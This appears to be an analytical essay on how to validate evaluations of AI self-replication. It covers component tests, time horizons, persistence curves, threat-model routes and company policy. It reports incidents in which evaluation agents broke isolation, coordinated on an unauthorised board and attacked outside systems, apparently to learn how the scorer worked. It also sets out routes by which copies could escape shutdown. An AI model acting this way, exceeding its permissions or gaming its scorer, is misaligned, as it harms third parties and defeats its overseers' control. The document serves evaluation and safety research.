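Checking whether two suites agree is a *convergent* test. Agreement is weak evidence if both teams begin with METR's list, because the suites would share any mistake in it. A better test would compare a suite built around renting servers with one built around hijacking computers. If they ranked agents similarly, the choice of threat model would matter less than it seems to.

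Comparing the suite with general benchmarks is a *discriminant* test, though not quite the usual kind. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should not correlate with emotional intelligence scores, because the theory treats the two as unrelated. But general ability probably helps with every step of replication, so suite scores should correlate somewhat with general benchmark scores. The test is whether the suite provides any information that a general benchmark doesn't.

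Suppose that suites A and B have a correlation of 0.8 across a group of agents, which looks like strong agreement. Let G be a score on a general benchmark. The *partial correlation* is the agreement that remains after allowing for G:

r(AB without G) = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Suppose two suites have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability (G), G alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. The partial correlation controlling for G is then about −0.05, so the agreement between the suites is no evidence for a separate ability. If each suite instead has a correlation of 0.6 with G, G alone would produce a correlation of only 0.36. The partial correlation is then about 0.69, which is good evidence for a separate ability.

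Nobody has enough suitable agents to do this precisely. With 20 agents, a partial correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.87, and this assumes the agents are independent. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the systems in AI evaluations are few and very similar to each other, so 20 of them may provide much less information than 20 unrelated people would.

The prediction about training comes from a distinction that Cronbach and Meehl discuss. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and her schoolwork also improves, the test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score rises, the test was a poor measure. A training experiment on replication would be more persuasive than correlations because the evaluator would have changed the ability herself.

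### How much of a score is general ability?

Several researchers have looked for general ability in benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues analysed results from 29 language models, and Ilić and Gignac identified a factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that affected every test they used. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, repeated this kind of analysis with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 sets of questions on topics such as sarcasm, logical deduction and the positions of shuffled objects.

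Models that did well on one set of questions tended to do well on the others. Correlations between pairs of sets averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. In an ordinary factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the sets shared.

Kearns thinks this factor mostly reflects model size. The factor scores rose with the number of parameters, even though the analysis had no information about size. When Kearns added size and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and score, two large factors replaced the dominant one. They accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variation, and a smaller third factor accounted for 14%.

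Kearns's own figures make me doubt that size explains so much. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size accounted for less than half of the differences between models on the dominant factor. That factor also split in nearly the same way when Kearns allowed for the curved relationship and left size out, so the curve seems to explain most of the split. When Kearns tried to predict scores on one set of questions from the others, size alone was a much worse predictor than estimates based on several capabilities.

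Training data and methods could easily produce the rest of the general factor. For example, developers can train two models of the same size on different amounts of text, which might affect their scores on every benchmark.

The smaller factor in Kearns's analysis may matter more for replication. It was strongest in questions that require several steps or keeping track of a changing situation, and it appeared mostly in the largest models. A system that replicates also has to keep track of which servers it has, what it has paid for and which copy is running where. But the questions were short and multiple-choice, and the leaderboard had no tests of safety or of agents working with tools. The result makes it plausible that long sequences of steps require something beyond general ability, but it doesn't show that a replication suite would measure it.

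If a suite turned out to measure only general ability, it could still be useful, because a developer would need some score at which to tighten security. However, a general benchmark would probably rank models about as well at a lower cost. The developer could also no longer claim that the suite detects a specific ability to replicate, or that a low score would reveal a very capable model that happens to be bad at replicating.

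To build a network for reasoning, Freiesleben would start with a well-established theory of human abilities and revise it for models. Kearns thinks applying such theories to models causes distortion, since people don't become more capable by gaining parameters. Neither approach helps much with replication, because no theory of human abilities includes copying oneself to another machine. Evaluators have to build that part of the network from scratch.

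### Time horizons as a rival scale

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It does not use a list of components for replication. Someone who believes that agents fail mainly because tasks are long could use it instead of a replication suite to judge how close a model is to completing any long task, including replication.

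METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 had already lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The scale is therefore of little use for measuring the strongest models of late 2026.

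Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people at least gives a value that doesn't depend on which models fail the task. But the measure works for agents only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. A person may need an afternoon to read a manual that an agent reads in seconds, and a captcha that a person solves in a moment may stop an agent.

AISI's simulated cyberattack, at about 20 hours of human work, gives a rough convergent check. If failures came at the constant rate that Ord describes, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete it with probability

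2^(−20/16) ≈ 0.42

The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three and six out of ten attempts, and both results easily fit this prediction. This is encouraging for the horizon because the two organisations used different tasks, but the evidence is weak. Results from so few attempts would fit many other predictions, and 16 hours was only a lower limit.

Replication is hard to place on this scale. Keeping a server running for a month might take a person three hours of work, spread over thirty days. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should find this easy if the task counts as three hours long, but the task is far outside METR's range if it counts as thirty days long. We can't tell from the horizon which length is right, because the difficulty may come from having to notice a problem on day 23 rather than from the amount of work.

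### Fixing the demand in advance

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, a stable property of how something would behave under certain conditions. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the capabilities of AI systems are dispositions too, and that evaluators should measure them the way an engineer measures fragility, by increasing the force on a glass until it breaks.

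They write the result as a probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π is the set of relevant conditions, and θ is the set of the system's properties. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs. If she varies what the task demands, she is measuring a capability. If she varies how much reason the system has to act, she is measuring a *propensity*, or tendency. Zhang and colleagues took a step towards measuring a propensity when they compared how agents on Kubernetes behaved under heavy traffic and under threat of removal. However, the two situations may have differed in difficulty as well.

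Like Borsboom's account, this one needs a causal claim, though a modest one. Voudouris and colleagues want evidence that changing the conditions changes the behaviour. They don't require finding the mechanism inside the model, so they avoid much of Freiesleben's objection to the causal account.

Their own worked example is arithmetic, where an evaluator might vary the number of steps and the number of digits. For replication, one natural demand is *how long a copy must keep running without human help*. An evaluator could measure it in four stages:

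1. She defines the system, including the model, scaffold, instructions and starting budget. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind safety filters to a glass in a protective box, and warn against confusing the fragility of the glass with that of the glass and box together.
2. She states why the demand should matter. A longer stay exposes the copy to more restarts, software updates and price changes.
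3. She sets the scale before any agent runs. She might require 1, 3, 7, 28 or 84 days, and let the obstacles arrive at random at a fixed average rate.
4. She runs the agent many times at each length and plots how often its copy is still working at the end.

The last two stages keep the test from being circular. A 28-day task is longer than a 7-day task whether or not agents fail it more often, so the evaluator can find that length doesn't affect the failure rate.

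But short tests can mislead her about long ones. The table gives two invented accounts of the same agent. In one, every copy has the same risk of failing each day, and half are gone after 14 days. In the other, the agent sets up 40% of its copies so well that they never fail, and the rest fail quickly.

| Required time | Copies still running if all face the same risk | Copies still running if 40% never fail |
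|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 95% |
| 3 days | 86% | 85% |
| 7 days | 71% | 71% |
| 28 days | 25% | 44% |
| 84 days | 2% | 40% |

An evaluator who stopped after a week couldn't tell these accounts apart, but their predictions for twelve weeks differ greatly. Voudouris and colleagues hope that evaluators can extrapolate from safe tests to dangerous conditions, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. They admit that the main scientific challenge is finding demands that safe and dangerous tasks share. Here, running some tests for 28 days would help a great deal, and a closed environment with a faster clock might make such tests practical.

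The curve also connects the measurement to the harm evaluators fear. Under the equal-risk account, an average copy lasts about 20 days. If a working copy makes a new one every 10 days, it leaves two successors on average and the population grows, whereas at one every 30 days it leaves about 0.7 and the population dies out. This gives the evaluator a threshold that doesn't depend on her suite's scoring rules, though it assumes that every copy is as capable as the original.

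Choosing persistence as the demand still requires a theory. A copy might last for months on an unmonitored server but only an hour once a cloud provider starts looking for it. An evaluator worried about the second case needs another scale, such as how often someone checks for unauthorised programs, and should vary it separately. But the number of days a copy survives matters both to people who expect copies to run on rented servers and to people who expect them to run on hijacked ones, so the two groups could argue about the same curve.

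### Has anything replicated in the wild?

A case of an AI system replicating outside anyone's control would provide a criterion for validating the construct, but no such case is available. The closest thing to real-world evidence is the published findings on incidents in 2026 in which agents reached outside systems.

In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

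Anthropic disclosed a smaller set of cases the same month. Three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can get into real computers that nobody asked them to attack. They also show that agents can get past the barriers around a test, a concern for anyone planning a closed test of replication. But the main findings don't include a model moving its weights to another machine and running there. There were many agents at Hugging Face because they were part of a large evaluation, not because they had copied themselves. The package on 15 systems was a program that a model had written, and such a program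 can spread without the model.

The incidents also provide little evidence about whether the agents could have replicated if they had tried. An agent can get information about a scorer without setting up a copy of itself. To compare the incidents fairly with component scores, an evaluator would need to know which agents had attempted replication and what stopped them.

The lack of reported cases is more reassuring if investigators would have been likely to find one. Suppose three systems had replicated. If each independently had an 80% chance of being discovered, the chance that all three would go unnoticed is less than 1%. If each had a 20% chance, it is about 51%. A system that was good at hiding would be the most dangerous case and the least likely to be reported.

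Even a reported case of autonomous replication would need interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A tester who validated her test against that rating would be using a criterion no better than the test. Similarly, if a company announced that its model had replicated, evaluators would have to check whether the company meant that the model had copied its weights, its scaffold or a program it had written.

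Validation can start with a rough criterion. Schoolteachers' judgments were the original criterion for Alfred Binet's intelligence test, and psychologists later trusted the test more than those judgments. Evaluators could use closed end-to-end runs as a similar initial criterion. But these runs still depend on a threat model, whereas the teachers had seen the children outside the test.

Real incidents are rare, but nobody designs them around a threat model. One clear case of a system replicating after it had failed a test of a supposedly necessary component would show that the component wasn't necessary. Incidents can also reveal abilities that evaluators haven't thought to test. For example, METR's 2023 list doesn't mention cooperating with other agents, yet hundreds of agents at Hugging Face shared what they had learned. An evaluator could now add a task that tests whether several agents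 are better at keeping a server running when they work together than when they work alone.

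## What can an evaluator claim from component results?

When a model fails a component test, an evaluator may want to conclude that it can't replicate. Her argument has four premises:

1. A model can replicate only if it can do component C.
2. A model that can do C, and is doing its best, would pass this test.
3. The evaluator's elicitation brought out the model's best performance.
4. The model failed the test.

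If all four premises are true, the model can't replicate. Evaluators can settle the fourth by reading the log of the run. They can probe the third by giving the model better tools, prompts and training, and the second by comparing the test with the obstacle it stands for. The first premise comes from the threat model, and no further testing of C can support it.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed in 2024 that regulators should make developers declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They discuss the assumptions that the threat modelling is comprehensive, that the tasks are good proxies and that the elicitation was adequate. These correspond closely to the first three premises. Under their proposal, development would halt if the developer couldn't justify the assumptions. This rule is very strict for replication, because nobody can show that a list of routes is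 complete. Declaring the assumptions is much easier than justifying them, and it at least lets readers see which one to challenge.

### Why failing and passing are different

A car can't run without fuel, so an empty tank shows that it won't get you to work. A full tank doesn't show that it will, because the battery may be flat.

An evaluator needs a different premise to conclude from a set of passes that a model can replicate, namely that any model able to do every listed component can also do the whole task. This premise is false if the list omits a necessary component, if the model does worse when it has to do the components in sequence, or if the tests were easier than the real obstacles. AISI gave much the same warning about perfect scores on its own component tests.

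The difference can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being able to replicate, and that a model that can't replicate would still pass her test 20% of the time. If she is certain of the first three premises, a failure lowers her estimate from 20% to zero, while a pass raises it only to about 56%, because a model that can't replicate might also have passed.

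She is unlikely to be certain. Suppose instead that each of the three premises has an independent 90% chance of holding for a model that can replicate, and that such a model fails the test if any of them doesn't hold. It then fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. After a failure, the chance that the model can replicate is

(0.2 × 0.27) / (0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08

After the model failed the test, the evaluator lowered her estimate of the chance that it can replicate from 20% to 8%. The failure is useful evidence, but it falls far short of showing that the model can't replicate.

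The fourth premise also needs care, because failed runs don't show that the success rate is zero. At 95% confidence, ten consecutive failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail, so a failure may not show that the model lacks the ability. A success still counts, because a poor scaffold can't make an incapable model succeed. If the evaluator instead helps too much, by supplying the server, the account and the password, a success doesn't show that the model could have got them. A failure despite this help is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

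### Is the component really necessary?

METR's 2023 list includes earning money, and one of AISI's tests requires a model to get past an identity check. Both abilities seem necessary if a model has to rent its servers. Albeu, an Albanian news site relaying a TechCrunch report, says that renting servers usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, which makes it harder for an agent to get them without human help.

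The word "sometimes" weakens the argument. If some providers don't check identities, a model that fails a check elsewhere can rent from them. A person could also pass the check for the model. METR's protocol allows for a thief who steals the weights and sets the model to work, and the thief could presumably open an account too.

Other routes avoid paying altogether. The table compares three of them with renting, assuming that no person helps.

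| What the model must do | Rented servers | Hijacked servers | Household devices | Its developer's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get money | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pass an identity check | With some providers | No | No | No |
| Break into machines | No | Yes | Yes | Only if its permissions are too narrow |
| Get weights onto another machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if the machines already share them |
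| Run on cheap, slow hardware | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keep others from shutting the copy down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that hijacks machines doesn't have to pay for them, but it has to find vulnerable ones with powerful enough chips, and The Decoder points out that proper defences would stop most attempts immediately. So a model that can't earn money may also be far from replicating by another route, but an evaluator can't use its poor earnings to show this.

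A developer's data centre is a more awkward case because it already has the machines, electricity and software to run models. Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-replication may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. An agent there might only need to start another instance of itself, which is much easier than installing a model on an unfamiliar server.

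Some evidence suggests that agents can get computing power by taking over machines. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a conference that November, he said they then came back and "took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". If he is even roughly right, the agents gained computing power without earning money or proving who they were. But his remark is a brief summary, and taking over machines isn't the same as running copies on them. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations.

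Hiding in a data centre may also be easier than it sounds. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July.

Copies that stay inside one company may be much less dangerous, because the company can turn off its own machines. But a company has no reason to look for copies it doesn't know about, and Albeu notes that switching off the original model may not be enough once copies are active on several systems. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether copies inside one company count as the harm she is worried about before she can decide whether getting money is necessary for that harm.

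### Three ways to repair the argument

An evaluator could narrow her conclusion to the claim that, without human help, the model can't replicate by renting servers from providers that check identities the way her test does. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the model can't replicate at all. It is also useful to the providers, because it suggests that their checks are working. A developer deciding how well to protect a model's weights would learn less from it.

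She could instead list every route she can think of and look for a necessary component that the model fails on each one:

replication → rented servers, or hijacked servers, or household devices, or …

A model that can't pass identity checks, break into anything or get new permissions inside its developer's systems would fail on all four routes in the table, unless a provider doesn't check identity. This supports a broader conclusion, but only with the further assumption that the table lists every route. Adding a route makes that assumption more credible but requires another test.

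The remaining option is to test only components that every route requires, but the table suggests that these are rare. Every route requires a running copy, but the work involved ranges from starting an extra instance to getting a model to run on an oven. Installation failures are also becoming uncommon as models improve. Zhou and Freeman found that a nine-billion-parameter model could start a model on eight of nine types of hardware.

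Keeping others from shutting the copy down is the only requirement in the table that applies to every route. It is also one of the hardest to test safely, because it depends on what real people would do to find and stop the copy. The components that evaluators can test well, such as passing an identity check, are often ones that a model can avoid.

### How a new route changes an old result

Suppose a developer tested a model in the summer of 2025, found that it couldn't pass identity checks, and concluded that it couldn't replicate. In October 2026, the developer's staff read about replication across household devices, which requires no identity checks. Their conclusion is now much weaker, even though the model's weights haven't changed and nobody has found a mistake in the test.

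In the earlier calculation, each of the first three premises had a 90% chance of holding, and a failure reduced the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 8%. Suppose she now thinks there is only a 50% chance that a replicating model would need this component, but keeps the other two premises at 90%. A model that can replicate would then fail the test about 60% of the time, and her estimate after a failure would be about 16% instead of 8%, so she would lose most of the reassurance the test gave her.

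Even 16% may be too low, since it assumes the same 20% starting point. Learning about an easier route is a reason to raise the starting point as well.

Before discarding an old result because of a new story about rogue AI, an evaluator should ask whether the model she tested could use the new route. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the models able to complete Zhou and Freeman's sequence reliably are too large for the cheap devices. If the developer's model from 2025 needs a server full of specialised chips, the household route only slightly weakens the old conclusion. Gray's point about data centres matters more, because the developer runs the model in one.

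Changes in the world can also make an old result less alarming. If cloud providers began to require a live video call before renting out a server, a model that had passed a test with a simple web form might no longer be able to rent one. Evaluators should therefore record which version of an obstacle they tested, as well as whether the model got past it.

### Validity belongs to a claim and its use

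In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take the view that a test's validity depends on what someone concludes from the results and what they use the conclusion for. On this view, a replication test is not valid or invalid in itself. The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl and to the psychologist Samuel Messick. Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, turned it into a procedure in which the tester writes out the whole argument from the score to the decision and then checks its steps.

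How much can be learned from the identity check depends on how the result will be used. A bank can learn a lot about whether its checks keep agents out by seeing models fail them. But those failures are very little help to a developer deciding whether it is safe to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights could open an account for the model.

Borsboom and colleagues disagree with this view, because on their causal account how people use the scores makes no difference to validity. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen object instead to Messick's attempt to bring every kind of validity under construct validity. As Salaudeen and colleagues explain, Lissitz and Samuelsen think a test that reliably predicts something useful can be valid for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what it measures. An evaluator could take this approach by showing that component scores predict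 the results of closed end-to-end runs. She couldn't yet do the same for replication in the wild, because there are no known cases to check the predictions against.

Salaudeen and colleagues want evaluators to first ask whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. They use "criterion" for anything evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. A model's success at International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can solve the textbook problems. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because reasoning is a construct that includes abilities the competition hardly tests.

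If the evaluator didn't measure what her claim is about, she also has to say whether her results predict it directly or only through a construct. For example, Olympiad results might predict textbook results because past models that did well on one did well on the other, or because both depend on mathematical reasoning. The second explanation needs evidence about reasoning too.

Here is how this might work for the nine-billion-parameter model that could start a model on eight types of hardware:

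| Claim | What the claim is about | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can start a model on these eight types of hardware | The criterion she measured | Enough runs under the conditions she has in mind |
| It can start a model on a device that it has just broken into | A different criterion | Evidence that success in the test predicts success there |
| It can replicate autonomously | A construct | A theory of the other components and how they combine, with results that support it |
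| Its developer should restrict access to it | A decision | All of the above, and an estimate of the harm from being wrong either way |

The evidence is the same in each row, but the claims get harder to support. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a result too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. They would rather evaluators narrow their claims than discard every imperfect test.

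People often move from a narrow claim to a broad one without noticing. For example, the website Live in the Future wrote that Palisade "proved that Anthropic's own model could do it four out of five times", where "it" meant self-replication. But in Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, not itself, and only on weakly defended machines.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the difficulty by replacing a construct with a criterion. Instead of claiming that a model can replicate autonomously, which leaves the conditions unspecified, she can claim that in at least half of runs, the agent's copy is still working after 28 days in a particular closed environment. People who disagree about what replication means can agree on whether this second claim is true, because it can be checked by counting runs. Someone still has to argue that the environment resembles the world.

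### Replication in company policies and European law

Companies and regulators have used replication either as a *threshold*, a result that triggers a particular response such as stronger security, or as a *risk factor*, one consideration among several in a wider judgment. A threshold requires a clear rule for deciding when a model has reached it, but vaguer evidence can be useful when replication is only a risk factor.

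Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated a 50% overall success rate on a list of component tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself. Because this rule averages across tasks, a model can reach 50% while failing at something replication requires. That matters less for an early warning than for a claim that the model can replicate. It is more worrying that a model could score below 50% and still be able to do the few things that one route to replication requires.

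In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for more general autonomy, based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would trigger further evaluation, but not automatically stricter safeguards. According to Live in the Future, the policy's third version, from February 2026, dropped self-replication entirely.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction. Its December 2023 Preparedness Framework put the ability to survive and replicate in the wild at "critical", the highest of its four risk levels, at which the company would have stopped developing the model. The April 2025 version made autonomous replication and adaptation a research category, which meant that OpenAI would continue to study it but the framework no longer set a level of ability that triggered specific safeguards.

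The European Union treats replication as a risk factor. The preamble to its AI Act mentions models making copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists self-replication among the capabilities that can contribute to loss of control. A company can therefore find that its model can copy itself and still judge the overall risk acceptable, for example because of its security.

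These changes can look like companies removing a test just as their models begin to pass it, and Live in the Future presents Palisade's result this way. But there is a reasonable case for dropping a replication threshold. If different routes to replication require different components, a fixed list will be too strict for some routes and too lenient for others. A threshold for hacking or general autonomy might give an earlier warning and cover more kinds of harm.

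The argument against this is that replication makes other failures harder to undo. A company can withdraw a model that is good at hacking, but not copies running on other people's machines. Thresholds for hacking and autonomy also don't directly measure whether copies keep running. A company could address this by keeping replication as a risk factor and requiring an end-to-end test once a model reaches some level of hacking or autonomy. It would then use the component results to decide when to run a better test, which requires much weaker evidence than deciding whether a model is safe.

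Salaudeen and colleagues see a similar danger in the AI Act's rules for classifying models. Article 51 refers to benchmarks as indicators of systemic risk, and developers of the models it covers have additional duties. If the benchmarks don't capture the risk, a low score can give regulators false confidence. Developers also have a reason to train for the test, which can change the score without changing the risk.

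### Rewriting a claim

Zhou and Freeman write that GLM-5.2 and stronger models are "capable of end to end replication" in their simplified evaluations. Most readers would take this to mean that GLM-5.2 copied itself from one device to another. Tom's Hardware explains what happened in more detail.

The test network consisted of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. Each had an open, passwordless port for the Android Debug Bridge, which developers use to control such devices. An agent program moved from machine to machine, transferring files and starting a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each. GLM-5.2 directed all this from a separate server because, with 744 billion parameters, it was far too large to run on the imitation devices.

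Other parts of the study used other models. Qwen3.5-9B started models on different types of hardware. A Gemma model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes.

An evaluator who put these results into one list could tick off running on cheap devices, starting a model on unfamiliar hardware and spreading through a network. But an AND rule requires a single system to have all the abilities, and here a different model showed each one. The models might work as a team, with GLM-5.2 directing the smaller ones, but then the team would depend on a large server that someone could switch off. The smaller models could also ask a larger one for help, but they couldn't make good use of it.

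A more defensible version of the claim would be longer:

> We considered the threat that an agent could spread a model across poorly protected household devices. In tests published in October 2026, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and directed the installation of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on eight imitation Android devices with open debugging ports. We counted a trial as complete only if GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices, transferred the files and started the model on each. It completed four of five trials and reached seven devices in the fifth. We have not shown that any model can copy itself across such devices. Readers should not rely on this last point after December 2026, or sooner if anyone releases a small model that can complete these steps.

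This specifies the threat model, the components, the conditions, the combination rule and an expiry date. It also gives the number of trials, which matters because four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%.

It will remain true that GLM-5.2 completed four of those five trials, but the reassurance that no model has been shown to copy itself this way can go out of date. The expiry date comes from Zhou and Freeman's forecast of when small models will match GLM-5.2. A developer who relied on the reassurance for a year would be ignoring the study's main warning.

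Besides an expiry date, an evaluator should name events that would end the claim early, such as a new model, a better scaffold for an old model, or a change in the theory. For example, the 15 television boxes show that a model can be spread across several devices, so an evaluator can't rule out small models replicating on household devices just because a model good enough to direct the process doesn't fit on one. Spreading GLM-5.2 in the same way looks impractical for now, since it takes up more than a terabyte and would need at least 250 boxes even if each could hold four gigabytes of it. But the claim now depends on how many devices a model can hijack and how slowly it can run and still replicate, and the original test measured neither.
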